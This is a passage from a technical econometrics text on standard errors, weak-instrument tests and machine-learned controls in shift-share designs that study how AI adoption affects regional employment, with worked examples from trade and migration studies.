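where $\nu_k$ is an unobserved national shock to industry $k$ and $u_i$ is purely local. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019), in *Shift-Share Designs*, derive errors of this form from a model of regional labour markets. Effects that differ between industries produce the same pattern. If AI destroys more jobs in insurance than elsewhere, the excess loss goes into the error of every town with insurers.

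Even a small correlation between towns' errors can make the reported standard error much too small when many towns share an industry. Suppose 700 towns each specialise in one of 20 industries, with 35 towns per industry, so that the instrument takes only 20 values. If the errors of towns in the same industry have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is $1 + 34\rho$ times what a formula for independent towns gives. With $\rho = 0.1$ that is 4.4, so the correct standard error is 2.1 times the reported one.

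### The placebo exercise

Adão and colleagues measured the problem using randomly generated industry shocks, which could not have affected employment or wages. They used actual changes in employment and wages in 722 US commuting zones between 2000 and 2007, and 1990 employment shares in 396 manufacturing industries. In each of 30,000 simulations, they drew a random number for each industry, built the shift-share variable, regressed the outcome on it and tested for an effect at the 5 percent level. A correct test would falsely find an effect in 5 percent of the samples. The table gives the actual percentages, including those for the two corrections they propose, AKM and AKM0.

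| Outcome | Robust, no clustering | Clustered by state | AKM | AKM0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment rate | 48.5 | 38.1 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Manufacturing employment | 55.7 | 44.8 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Non-manufacturing employment | 23.2 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Average wage | 47.3 | 34.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Manufacturing wage | 26.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 4.5 |

For the employment rate, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.00 across the samples, while the median state-clustered standard error was 0.92.

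These figures probably overstate the problem in the original China study. The actual employment changes include the effect of real Chinese imports, which affected zones with similar industries in similar ways, and in the placebo regression that effect becomes part of the error. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (Ferman, 2026) reports a simulation with 100 groups, independent errors and a real effect. The ordinary test was accurate, but a placebo check of this kind wrongly indicated a problem in 99.8 percent of samples.

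Ferman therefore repeated the exercise for the China study in two other ways. State-clustered tests rejected in 41 percent of samples with the original method, in 32 percent after removing the estimated effect of imports, and in 24 percent when the outcome came from the 1980s, before the import surge. The two alternatives show a smaller problem than the original method did, but a test with a nominal 5 percent level is still unusable if it rejects in 24 percent of samples.

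### The AKM formula

The AKM standard error, which takes its name from the authors' initials, starts from the same change in the order of summation as the exogenous-shifts argument. Without controls, the sampling error of the estimate comes from

$$\sum_i z_i\,\varepsilon_i = \sum_k g_k R_k, \qquad R_k = \sum_i s_{ik}\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $R_k$ adds up the errors of all regions, weighted by how much of industry $k$ each one has. Hartford and Des Moines both contribute to the insurance total, so their errors accumulate there instead of counting as separate draws. If the shifts are independent with mean zero, the variance of the sum is $\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(g_k) R_k^2$. Replacing $\mathrm{Var}(g_k)$ with $g_k^2$ and the errors with regression residuals gives

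$$\mathrm{se}_{\text{AKM}}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \hat g_k^2\,\hat R_k^2}}{\left|\sum_i z_i^{\perp} x_i\right|}$$

With controls, $\hat g_k$ is the coefficient on industry $k$'s share in a regression of $z_i^{\perp}$, the instrument net of controls, on all the shares. If every region had only one industry, the formula would reduce to ordinary clustering by industry.

The derivation allows errors to be related across regions in any way, because the randomness comes entirely from the shifts. However, the shifts must be independent, or at least independent between known groups of industries. Adão and colleagues tested this requirement by giving all the detailed industries within each broad (two-digit) industry the same random shift. AKM then rejected the null in 31 percent of samples and AKM0 in 36 percent. Clustering the shifts by broad industry lowered these rates to 6.3 and 5.2 percent.

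AI exposure scores are unlikely to be independent across industries, because an error in the score for clerks changes the score of every industry that employs them. Felten and colleagues' index is a weighted average of ratings for 52 abilities, so an instrument built from it contains at most 52 independent shifts, however many industries and counties the data cover. The AKM argument also assumes exogenous shifts, so it doesn't apply to a study that relies on exogenous shares.

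### AKM0 and the Anderson-Rubin test

The AKM interval is still a Wald interval, so it fails when the first stage is weak. AKM0 calculates the residuals at the candidate effect $b$ instead of at the estimate. The researcher regresses $y_i - b x_i$ on the controls alone, forms the industry totals $\hat R_k(b)$ from the residuals, and rejects $b$ if

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i z_i^{\perp}(y_i - b x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_k \hat g_k^2\,\hat R_k(b)^2} > 3.84$$

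The first-stage term $\sum_i z_i^{\perp} x_i$ has cancelled out, leaving an AR test of whether the instrument predicts $y_i - b x_i$, with a variance that allows for shared industries. Adão and colleagues describe the resulting interval as a generalisation of Anderson and Rubin's, and state that it remains valid when the shift-share instrument is weak. Like any AR set, it can be unbounded.

An ordinary AR set protects against a weak first stage but not against incorrect standard errors. In the earlier example of an instrument that adds 4 points to AI use, the balanced sample had an F of 64 and an AR set from −0.45 to −0.04. Suppose that the correct standard errors are twice as large, roughly the gap in the placebo exercise, and that the covariance rises in proportion. F then falls to 16 and the AR set widens to −0.94 to 0.07, so the original set excluded zero only because its standard errors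 were too small.

Clustering the AR test by state doesn't account for industries shared across states. Meng proves that a cluster-robust AR test with machine-learned controls is valid at any instrument strength, but the proof requires independent clusters. Commuting zones can't be grouped into independent clusters because almost every zone shares some industries with almost every other.

### What happens to the China estimates

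Adão and colleagues recalculated the confidence intervals for the China study, allowing shifts to be correlated within three-digit industries. The estimates show the effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker, in percentage points of the working-age population for employment and in percent for wages.

| Outcome | Estimate | Clustered by state | AKM | AKM0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All employment | −0.77 | −1.12 to −0.42 | −1.25 to −0.30 | −1.69 to −0.39 |
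| Manufacturing employment | −0.60 | −0.79 to −0.40 | −0.84 to −0.35 | −1.01 to −0.36 |
| Non-manufacturing employment | −0.18 | −0.45 to 0.10 | −0.54 to 0.18 | −0.84 to 0.14 |
| Average weekly wage | −0.76 | −1.26 to −0.26 | −1.37 to −0.15 | −1.77 to −0.17 |

Across all the outcomes examined, the confidence intervals are on average 24 percent longer with AKM and 65 percent longer with AKM0, but no conclusion about statistical significance changes. The correction is much smaller than the placebo exercise suggests, probably in part because these regressions include the original study's full set of controls and the placebo regressions had none.

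The AKM0 intervals extend much further towards large job losses, and for all employment they include an effect 2.2 times the estimate. Adão and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to a chance correlation between the industry totals and the cubes of the shifts, which would disappear with enough industries. A weak first stage doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the reduced form has no first stage and its interval is equally asymmetric.

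The first-stage estimate became more precise with AKM standard errors. The coefficient is 0.63, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.81 when clustered by state and 0.53 to 0.73 with AKM, which imply F-statistics of about 47 and 150. Adão and colleagues suggest that imports to other rich countries account for most of the industry-level variation in American imports, so regions with similar industries share little first-stage error. This needs to be checked for AI adoption, because cloud computing and other digital investment could easily leave industry patterns in the first-stage error.

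The correction can also be negligible. When Adão and colleagues used Bartik's original instrument, national employment growth by industry, to estimate how wages respond to employment, AKM and state-clustered standard errors gave almost the same confidence interval, because total employment growth absorbs most industry shocks. AI hiring is only one of many shocks to an industry, so an AI instrument is more like the import instrument in this respect.

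### Running the regression by industry

The industry-level regression of Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel gives the same estimate as the regional one but, as *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) points out, a different standard error. This makes it useful here because, with one row per industry, ordinary robust standard errors are valid under essentially the same conditions as AKM standard errors.

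For each industry, the regression's outcome and treatment are averages of employment growth and AI adoption across regions, weighted by the industry's share in each region, after partialling out the controls. Any industry-level control that enters the regional regression as a share-weighted average enters this regression directly.

Borusyak and colleagues show that the industry-level standard error is numerically identical to the AKM standard error when there are no controls. In their main China regressions with controls, the AKM standard error was 10 to 15 percent larger. The industry-level version also works when the AKM formula breaks down, such as when there are more industries than regions or when two industries have proportional shares. The China data include two industries with proportional shares because a 1987 revision split salted nuts from confectionery, and the China study divided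 the earlier employment between the new codes in fixed proportions. Applying the AR test to the industry averages gives an interval that is also robust to a weak instrument.

The first-stage F should also be calculated from the industry-level regression. If Hartford and Des Moines share unobserved reasons for adopting AI, a regional F wrongly treats them as independent evidence of the instrument's strength. Borusyak and colleagues average the shift-share instrument by industry, as they do adoption. They then regress average adoption on the averaged instrument, using the industry shifts to instrument for it, and square the t-statistic to get F. The coefficient is the same as in the regional first stage, but its standard error allows for shared industries. In their simulations, the usual rules of thumb for F worked as well for this version as for an ordinary industry-level study.

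Working by industry also makes it easy to see how much information the data contain. The effective number of shocks in the China data is 192 across industries and periods, or 58 after grouping by three-digit industry. If services count as one more industry, with an import shift of zero, the number falls to 3.5. Adão and colleagues ran their placebo with a random shift for the whole non-manufacturing sector, which averages 77.5 percent of local employment, and both AKM and AKM0 rejected the true null of no effect in more than three quarters of samples. Trade economists can leave services out, but a study of AI has to include them, so it needs data that divide services into narrow industries.

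The choice of industry-level controls can matter more than the standard error. The China estimate for manufacturing employment shrank from −0.60 to −0.27, and its standard error only from 0.11 to 0.10, when Borusyak and colleagues controlled for the lagged manufacturing share separately in each period. This removes any decline common to all manufacturing.

### When there are few industries

AKM and the industry-level regression both rely on large-sample approximations that treat industries as the sample. Ferman checked these approximations in three published designs by drawing random shifts while keeping each study's actual shares and controls. The table shows how often tests at the 5 percent level rejected the null hypothesis. The last two columns remove the estimated effect first and use geographic clusters (states in the US and larger regions in Brazil).

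| Design | Regions | Industries | AKM | AKM0 | Geographic clusters | Geographic clusters, earlier outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese imports, US | 722 | 395 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 31.7 | 22.6 |
| Industrial robots, US | 722 | 19 | 35.5 | 29.6 | 25.6 | 4.9 |
| Trade liberalisation, Brazil | 411 | 20 | 54.7 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The robot study has as many regions as the China study, but it has only 19 industries, and the corrections fail badly with so few. Huang's European AI instrument has 27 industries, so it is much closer to the robot design than to the China design.

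Other simulations are more encouraging. With 20 broad manufacturing industries, Adão and colleagues found rejection rates of 12 percent for AKM and 5.8 percent for AKM0, although the typical AKM0 interval was nearly twice as long as necessary. Borusyak and colleagues found a rate of about 7 percent with an effective number of industries of 20. The robot and Brazil designs probably do worse because of their particular shares and controls, so researchers can't conclude from the number of industries alone that a correction is safe. They can run the same simulation on their own data, but should check more than one significance level. Ferman's earlier *Assessing Inference Methods* (2019) found that tests which impose the null can look accurate at 5 percent and reject far too often at 10 percent, because their standard errors grow with the estimate. With $K$ industries and no controls except a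 constant, the AKM0 t-statistic can never exceed $\sqrt{K}$, so with three industries it could never reach 1.96.

State-clustered standard errors can be unreliable even when they do well in checks on outcomes from before the shock. They do well in the robot and Brazil designs. In the 2019 paper, AKM standard errors produced significant "effects" on these earlier outcomes in both designs, and geographic clustering did not. But Ferman warns that with so few industries these checks often miss a real problem. When he simulated correlated errors that made the state-clustered test in the robot design reject 15 percent of the time, the check flagged the problem in only 46 to 60 percent of samples. State clustering also works poorly when there are few clusters. In a simple simulation with treatment assigned by group, cluster-robust 5 percent tests rejected 30 percent of the time with 4 groups, 14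 percent with 8 and 8 percent with 16. Population weights make this worse. In the 2019 paper, weighted regressions had large distortions even with 48 states and no correlation between them.

Randomisation tests avoid large-sample approximations. *Randomization Inference Tests for Shift-Share Designs* (Alvarez, Ferman and Oliveira, 2022) develops them for designs with few or concentrated industries. In the simplest version, the researcher calculates $y_i - b x_i$ for a candidate effect $b$ and measures its association with the instrument. The researcher then shuffles the shifts among industries many times and counts how often the shuffled instrument gives an association at least as strong. Like the AR test, this test is valid however weak the first stage is, provided that the effect is the same everywhere.

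The test is exact only if each industry was equally likely to receive each shift. This is implausible for AI, because software publishers were always going to do more AI hiring than household appliance stores. Shuffling shifts only among similar industries is more credible, but dividing 27 industries into small groups leaves few possible arrangements, so the test may be unable to rule out even large effects.

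## What flexible controls do to validity and strength

Shift-share studies usually control for other characteristics of places, such as the share of graduates. The instrument then only has to be unrelated to the hidden causes of employment growth among places with similar characteristics. Ordinary 2SLS adjusts for these characteristics by fitting straight lines, which can leave some confounding in the estimate. Machine learning can fit curves, but it also changes how much of the instrument's variation remains to predict AI adoption.

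### How straight-line controls fail

Suppose towns fall into three equal groups by their share of graduates, coded 0, 1 and 2. Computing firms cluster in the most educated towns, so the instrument averages 1, 1 and 4 in the three groups. Employment in the most educated towns also grows 3 points faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Within each group, the instrument is 1 above the group's average in half the towns and 1 below it in the other half. AI use rises one for one with the instrument, and each point of AI use lowers employment growth by 0.2 points.

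| Graduate share | Average instrument | Extra growth unrelated to AI | Instrument left after fitting a line | Extra growth left after fitting a line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle (1) | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| High (2) | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A straight line can't fit the jump between the middle and high groups. The misfit leaves the same pattern in the instrument and in growth, so the regression attributes some of education's effect to AI. The covariance of the remaining instrument with AI use is 1.5, and its covariance with growth is −0.2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is 0.2/1.5 = 0.13, so AI appears to create jobs. Subtracting each group's average leaves only the differences of plus or minus 1 within groups, which give the true effect of −0.2.

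If the instrument's group averages had been 1, 2.5 and 4, the linear control would have removed every difference between them and so would have worked however unevenly growth varied with education.

The same condition, which Blandhol and colleagues call "rich covariates", matters when AI's effect differs between places. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) explains their result. The 2SLS coefficient is an average of causal effects with no negative weights only if the instrument's average is linear in the controls. Otherwise, the coefficient can be negative even when every underlying effect is positive. A separate indicator for every combination of characteristics would guarantee the condition, but 722 commuting zones are too few for that.

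Blandhol and colleagues recommend checking the condition with RESET, a standard specification test. The researcher regresses the instrument on the controls, then adds powers of the fitted values and tests whether they improve the fit. Słoczyński and colleagues apply the test to a study of whether joining an employer's 401(k) pension plan makes people more likely to hold an individual retirement account. With the original controls, the estimate was 2.7 percentage points and statistically significant, but the test firmly rejected linearity. A specification with more flexible terms for income, age and family size passed the test and reduced the estimate to 1.7 points. The standard error was 1.3 in both cases.

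For shift-share instruments, the problem is less serious under the exogenous-shifts route. If an industry's expected shift depends only on its growth in computer investment, $q_k$, then

$$E[z_i \mid s, q] = \sum_k s_{ik}\,E[g_k \mid q_k]$$

When $E[g_k \mid q_k]$ is linear in $q_k$, this sum is linear in the share-weighted control $Q_i$ and the sum of shares. If the expectation is curved, the researcher can add share-weighted averages of $q_k^2$. A few well-chosen industry-level controls can therefore replace machine learning. Instruments built from fixed exposure scores rely on exogenous shares instead, and a town's share of insurers, for example, need not be linear in its share of graduates.

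### Double machine learning with an instrument

Double machine learning (DML) replaces the straight lines with flexible predictions. It starts from the partially linear model

$$y_i = \beta x_i + h(w_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad E[\varepsilon_i \mid z_i, w_i] = 0$$

where $w_i$ is the list of controls and $h$ can have any shape. AI adoption still enters linearly, with a single effect $\beta$. The procedure is:

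1. Divide the places into groups called folds, for example five.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, train three separate models that predict employment growth, AI adoption and the instrument from the controls.
3. Use the models to make predictions for the fold set aside, and subtract them from the actual values. This gives the residuals $\tilde y_i$, $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde z_i$.
4. Repeat until every place has residuals from models that never saw it.
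5. Calculate $\hat\beta = \sum_i \tilde z_i \tilde y_i \,/ \sum_i \tilde z_i \tilde x_i$.

The AR test uses the same residuals. For a candidate effect $b$ and clusters $c$, Meng gives the statistic as

$$\mathrm{AR}(b) = \frac{\left(\sum_i \tilde z_i(\tilde y_i - b\tilde x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_c \left(\sum_{i \in c} \tilde z_i(\tilde y_i - b\tilde x_i)\right)^2}$$

and the confidence set contains every $b$ for which it is at most 3.84.

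*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) describes two biases that this procedure reduces. One is overfitting bias, which arises when a model makes predictions for places it was trained on. A flexible model can memorise 722 zones, leaving residuals close to zero. Cross-fitting prevents this by training and predicting on different folds.

Machine-learning methods simplify their predictions to keep out noise, which introduces errors that cause regularisation bias. Residualising the instrument as well as the outcome makes the estimate insensitive to these errors when they are small. Suppose the predictions of the instrument are wrong by $a(w)$ and those of $y - \beta x$ by $c(w)$. The true residuals average zero at every value of $w$, so the error in the numerator of the AR statistic averages $E[a(w)\,c(w)]$. If each error is about a tenth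 of its variable's standard deviation, this average is at most about a hundredth of the product of the two standard deviations.

For a candidate $b$ other than the true effect, $c(w)$ includes $b$ times the error in predicting adoption. The test therefore needs more accurate predictions at distant candidate values, as Meng points out, which makes the far ends of a wide AR set its least reliable part.

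The usual DML interval is a Wald interval, so it still fails with a weak instrument. Ma's (2023) *Identification-robust inference for the LATE with high-dimensional covariates* introduced one of the earliest tests that handles both a weak instrument and many controls. The test covers a binary treatment and a binary instrument, uses lasso (a linear regression that drops unhelpful variables) for prediction, and reduces to an AR test when there is one instrument. In Ma's simulations, standard DML intervals excluded the true effect too often when few people responded to the instrument. A conventional weak-instrument test that used all the controls rejected the true effect too often when there were nearly as many controls as observations.

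Ma also re-examined a study of railways and city growth in nineteenth-century Prussia, with about 900 observations and 200 covariates. The new confidence intervals were 49 to 92 percent shorter than the conventional ones, so robust inference with machine learning doesn't always reduce precision. But Ma's theory assumes independent observations, so it doesn't cover regions that share industries.

*Identification and Inference with Machine-Learned Instruments* (Yu, 2026) shows that the protection against prediction errors holds for a fixed instrument whether or not effects differ between units. That protection can fail when machine learning combines many instruments into a single prediction of treatment and the units with larger effects also choose different levels of treatment. The estimate then drifts towards a weighted average that depends on the algorithm. Yu lists shift-share designs among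 the applications. A researcher who lets an algorithm choose the weights on 188 industry shares would run into this problem, but the usual single instrument avoids it.

### Why better controls can raise or lower strength

Removing variation from an instrument might seem bound to weaken it. Meng shows that this isn't so if the set of controls is fixed and the model for adoption is right. With one instrument, the measure of strength is

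$$C = \frac{(E[\tilde z \tilde x])^2}{E[\tilde z^2]}$$

If the researcher's prediction of the instrument differs from its true conditional average by $d(w)$, the residual becomes $\tilde z + d(w)$. Correct adoption residuals average zero at every $w$, so the numerator stays the same, while the denominator rises by $E[d(w)^2]$. Strength is therefore greatest when the prediction equals the true conditional average, because any predictable part left in the instrument only adds noise to the first stage.

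The result can reverse if the model for adoption is wrong. The table shows $C$ for the three groups of towns, next to the median effective F from a simulation by Meng. The simulation has 1,500 observations and a curved relationship between the controls and the instrument. Its linear method is ridge regression, and its flexible method is a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

| Model for adoption | Towns: linear model for instrument | Towns: flexible model for instrument | Meng: linear model for instrument | Meng: flexible model for instrument |
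| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.67 | 1.0 | 34 | 57 |
| Linear | 1.5 | 1.0 | 152 | 93 |

With linear models for both variables, the towns' instrument looks 50 percent stronger than it is. The jump in computing between the middle and high groups remains in both residuals, which inflates the first-stage estimate of the instrument's effect on adoption. Replacing the linear 2SLS controls with flexible ones throughout lowers the measured strength from 1.5 to 1.0. The lower figure is correct because the lost strength came from the same variation that had biased the estimate to +0.13.

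A fall in F after switching to machine learning can therefore mean that the linear version exaggerated the instrument's strength, or that the new predictions are bad. Meng recommends checking the adoption model first, then how well the instrument model predicts in held-out folds.

### Overfitting, richer controls and leakage

Overfitting shows up as a negative out-of-fold R-squared, which means the model predicts held-out values of the instrument worse than their overall average would. The errors then add noise to the residual. Meng found this in data on 91,282 criminal cases in Miami–Dade, where judge leniency is the instrument for release before trial. A random forest left the instrument with 26 percent more variance than it had before. If its covariance with release stayed the same, this alone would cut F by about a fifth. The actual F was 14.2, against 20.1 with ridge regression. Switching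 from ridge to the random forest hardly changed the estimated effect of release on conviction, from −0.48 to −0.44, but it widened the AR set from [−1.02, −0.04] to [−1.12, 0.10], which includes zero.

The random assignment of cases to folds also affected the result. With ridge regression for all three predictions, the AR set included zero in two of six random partitions. Researchers can choose a favourable partition as easily as a favourable exposure index, so they should report results from several partitions.

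Meng's result covers modelling existing controls better, but adding new ones can still weaken the instrument. David Card's study used growing up near a college as an instrument for years of schooling. Using this instrument on a fixed sample of 2,182 men, Meng added controls in five steps. The effective F fell from about 7.5 to 2.5, though not at every step, and the AR confidence set was the whole real line with the three richest sets of controls. The instrument's variance barely changed, but the first-stage slope fell from 0.26 to 0.12 because the controls accounted for much of the link between living near a college and staying in education.

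The estimated return to schooling stayed between about 0.04 and 0.08 with linear predictions of the instrument, so the point estimates did not reveal the instrument's weakness. That weakness doesn't prove that the simpler specification was wrong. Some of the later controls describe the men's circumstances when their wages were recorded, and schooling may have affected those circumstances. Controlling for them can remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

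Researchers studying AI face the same choice about whether to control for cloud computing, and they cannot settle it from the data. Suppose an AI instrument and a matching cloud instrument had a correlation of 0.92, the same as the correlation between sector-level use of the two technologies. Controlling for the cloud instrument would remove about 85 percent of the AI instrument's variance. If the first-stage slope and error variance stayed the same, an F of 64 would fall to about 10.

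Leakage arises when related observations fall into different folds. Meng illustrates it with a dataset on college distance and schooling, in which 4,739 people come from 43 groups that approximate states. The model for the instrument had an out-of-fold R-squared of 0.78 with randomly shuffled folds, but −0.07 when Meng kept each group in a single fold. With shuffled folds, the model had learned the sample's geography from people in the same groups as those held out. Using those folds would have removed most of the instrument's variation, even though every diagnostic looked excellent.

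The groups also affect the standard errors. In the same data, conventional 2SLS gives a return to schooling of 0.052 with a standard error of 0.020 when it treats people as independent. Clustering by the 43 groups raises the standard error to 0.065, and the AR set runs from −0.10 to 0.23. Much of the original precision came from ignoring geography, and clustering removes it even without machine learning.

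### How accurate the cross-fitted AR test is

Meng simulated the test to see how often a nominal 95 percent confidence set contains the true effect. In the main designs, with effective F values from about 1 to 500, coverage was between 93.8 and 96.8 percent. With clustered data, coverage was about 95 percent for the cluster-robust version, but only 51 and 69 percent in the two designs for the version that ignored clusters.

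Coverage fell short in some harder designs, ranging from 92.0 to 96.1 percent across eleven of them. The lowest value came from a flexible model for the instrument with an effective F of about 33, so a high effective F doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. When the researcher had to estimate the instrument itself from other cases in clustered data, coverage fell to 91.2 percent and the median effective F dropped from 9.6 to 2.0.

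These shortfalls are small compared with the distortion from ignoring clusters. A nominal 5 percent test is still usable if it rejects a true null 8 or 9 percent of the time, but not if it does so 49 percent of the time. How regional studies of AI handle shared industries is therefore likely to matter more than whether they use lasso or a random forest.

### Three migration studies before and after

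The closest evidence for AI instruments comes from migration research. In *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables*, Baiardi, Clarke and colleagues (2026) re-analysed three studies whose shift-share instruments combine earlier settlement patterns with national inflows from each country of origin. They compared changes within places over time, splitting the data into two folds and keeping all of a place's observations in the same fold. They used three algorithms: lasso, a small neural network, and gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees in sequence. The baseline is a 2SLS regression on the same changes with linear controls.

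Marco Tabellini's 2020 study covers European immigration to 180 American cities in 1910, 1920 and 1930. Its instrument combines shares based on where immigrants lived in 1900 with national flows that leave out each city's own immigrants. The two outcomes are how conservative a city's members of Congress were, measured from their votes, and the log occupational score, which estimates the income of native-born workers from their occupations.

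| Method | Conservatism: F | Estimate | AR set | Occupational score: F | Estimate | AR set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2SLS | 18.2 | 1.77 | 0.05 to 3.50 | 99.5 | 0.095 | 0.017 to 0.173 |
| Lasso | 49.3 | 2.74 | 0.38 to 4.46 | 78.5 | 0.042 | −0.103 to 0.166 |
| Neural network | 43.8 | 2.36 | −0.05 to 4.56 | 74.7 | 0.010 | −0.121 to 0.144 |
| Boosting | 38.1 | 2.84 | 0.01 to 4.92 | 59.9 | 0.065 | −0.133 to 0.175 |

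Flexible controls at least doubled the F-statistic for conservatism and raised the estimate. For the occupational score, the instrument stayed strong but the effect was no longer significant. When Baiardi and colleagues added a longer list of city characteristics, the effects on both outcomes were insignificant with every method, including 2SLS. The F-statistic for conservatism was then 9.3 with 2SLS and between 16.5 and 22.0 with machine learning.

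Baiardi and colleagues attribute the gain in strength to better adjustment, but the algorithms may have removed less variation. The whole model's typical error in predicting conservatism was 0.23 with 2SLS and 0.41 to 0.42 with machine learning. Part of that gap is artificial, because 2SLS fitted 77 controls to 303 observations and its errors were measured on the same data. Still, each algorithm trained on only about half of the cities. The published table gives the algorithms' errors in predicting the instrument, but not the out-of-fold R-squared needed to tell which explanation is right.

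**European regions.** Two studies by Moriconi, Peri and Turati (2019, 2022) examine how high-skilled and low-skilled immigration affected political attitudes in twelve European countries between 2007 and 2016. Both used data on individual voters, which Baiardi and colleagues averaged by region, leaving 146 to 327 observations on about 114 regions. The table gives the three DML figures for lasso, the neural network and boosting, in that order.

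| Outcome and type of immigration | 2SLS: F | 2SLS: estimate (AR set) | DML: F | DML: estimates | DML: AR sets as printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for welfare state, high-skilled | 39.5 | 0.054 (0.029 to 0.081) | 5.9, 5.1, 2.1 | 0.37, 0.59, 0.34 | Two rays, two rays, whole line |
| Support for welfare state, low-skilled | 10.4 | 0.050 (0.003 to 0.159) | 1.7, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.06, 0.33, −0.78 | Whole line for all three |
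| Support for public education, high-skilled | 39.5 | 0.024 (−0.004 to 0.055) | 5.9, 5.1, 2.1 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.19 | Whole line for all three |
| Support for public education, low-skilled | 10.4 | −0.088 (−0.250 to −0.022) | 1.7, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.13, −0.28, −0.07 | Whole line for all three |
| Nationalist voting, high-skilled | 37.5 | −0.049 (−0.140 to 0.025) | 5.4, 5.7, 3.4 | −0.10, −0.05, −0.02 | Whole line for all three |
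| Nationalist voting, low-skilled | 8.3 | 0.084 (−0.028 to 0.316) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.04 | −2.56, −0.09, 1.41 | Whole line for all three |
| Trust in parliament, high-skilled | 19.1 | 0.067 (−0.015 to 0.174) | 7.0, 8.0, 8.4 | 0.01, −0.04, 0.05 | Bounded for all three |
| Trust in parliament, low-skilled | 16.4 | 0.050 (−0.030 to 0.181) | 5.1, 0.6, 1.9 | 0.14, 0.34, 0.21 | Bounded, whole line, whole line |
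| Favourable view of immigration, high-skilled | 19.1 | −0.023 (−0.168 to 0.041) | 7.0, 8.0, 8.4 | −0.03, −0.11, −0.07 | Bounded for all three |
| Favourable view of immigration, low-skilled | 16.4 | −0.100 (−0.233 to −0.026) | 5.1, 0.6, 1.9 | 0.07, −0.31, −0.25 | Bounded, whole line, two rays |

Under DML, every F statistic fell below 10, including the one for the high-skilled instrument, which looked strong under 2SLS. All the bounded DML sets include zero, so none of the four significant 2SLS results remains significant in the printed sets.

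However, some of the printed AR sets can't be right. For the welfare state and high-skilled immigration, the AR statistic for a zero effect is 13.1 with lasso, which rejects zero at the 1 percent level, yet the printed set contains zero. An F above 3.84 should also give a bounded set. The published first-stage coefficient is 0.487 (standard error 0.199) and the published estimate is 0.368 (0.189), so the reduced form is 0.179, and the AR statistic implies that its standard error is 0.049. If all these numbers come from the same residuals, the recalculated AR set is roughly 0.13 to 2.0. The neural network's figures give about 0.25 to 4.0. Both recalculated sets point to a positive effect, as the AR tests indicate, but their upper limits are around 15 times their lower ones.

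Even the recalculated sets deserve caution. Moving from 2SLS to lasso cut the first-stage coefficient by 70 percent but doubled the reduced form, from 0.09 to 0.18. With two folds, each algorithm trained on about 57 regions, which is very few for fitting a curved relationship in several variables and their earlier values. Five folds would have given each about 90. The weak first stage may reflect either poor predictions or real confounding that 2SLS missed.

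Simulations by Baiardi and colleagues in the same work suggest that either explanation is possible. The simulated data had nonlinear confounding, a true effect of 0.5 and an almost irrelevant instrument, with a first-stage coefficient of 0.001. With 100 units observed for ten periods, 2SLS gave an average first-stage F-statistic of 193 and an estimate three times the true effect. Lasso and the neural network gave F-statistics below 3, correctly indicating a weak instrument. But boosting gave 37, so leftover confounding can make an instrument look strong even when the controls are flexible.

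The problem persisted in larger samples. With 5,000 units, the average F was 34 for lasso and 32 for the neural network. Baiardi and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in larger samples, but almost all of the measured strength must have come from confounding that the algorithms failed to remove. A coefficient of 0.001 adds only about 45,000 × 0.001² = 0.045 to F if the instrument and the first-stage error have similar variances.

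When the simulated instrument was truly strong, flexible controls reduced bias. The 2SLS estimate was about twice the true effect at every sample size, while the bias of lasso and the neural network was always below 0.1. Boosting had a bias of 0.45 with 100 units, 0.28 with 500 and 0.19 with 1,000. The choice of algorithm therefore still matters a good deal in a study of 722 commuting zones.

Słoczyński and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the pension example, with 9,275 people. Six algorithms gave estimates from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, and only one estimate was significant at the 5 percent level. They recommend reporting results from at least two or three algorithms, or combining the algorithms with weights based on how well each predicts.

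### Commuting zones, industries and folds

The instrument is built from only 27 industry shifts, which limits what an algorithm can learn about it, even from 722 commuting zones. Hartford and Des Moines are both insurance towns, so if they fall into different folds, the data used to train the model are not independent of the data used to test it. This is the same leakage as in the college data, except that it comes from shared industries instead of state borders.

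The choice of covariates can weaken the instrument further. The instrument is an exact linear function of the industry shares, so an algorithm that receives all 27 shares as controls can predict it perfectly and leave no residual. A long list of detailed local characteristics may have nearly the same effect, because together they predict the industry mix. Researchers should therefore give the algorithm variables they believe confound the comparison, such as education and age structure, and handle industry-level confounders with share-weighted controls.

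A reasonable starting point is to keep all periods of a zone, and all zones of a state, in the same fold. This deals with local spillovers but not with links between distant zones that have similar industry mixes, such as Hartford and Des Moines. The researcher can also group zones by industry mix and keep each group in one fold. A large drop in the instrument's out-of-fold R-squared compared with random folds would reveal leakage. However, if every software town is in the held-out fold, the algorithm must make predictions for a kind of town absent from its training data. Neither arrangement is clearly right, so a result that changes between them is fragile.

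Some AI instruments are themselves estimated, and Meng's treatment of such instruments also requires the researcher to construct them for each fold from data outside it. When the shift is national growth in AI jobs, this would mean recalculating that growth without any of the zones in the fold, not just without the zone whose instrument is being calculated.

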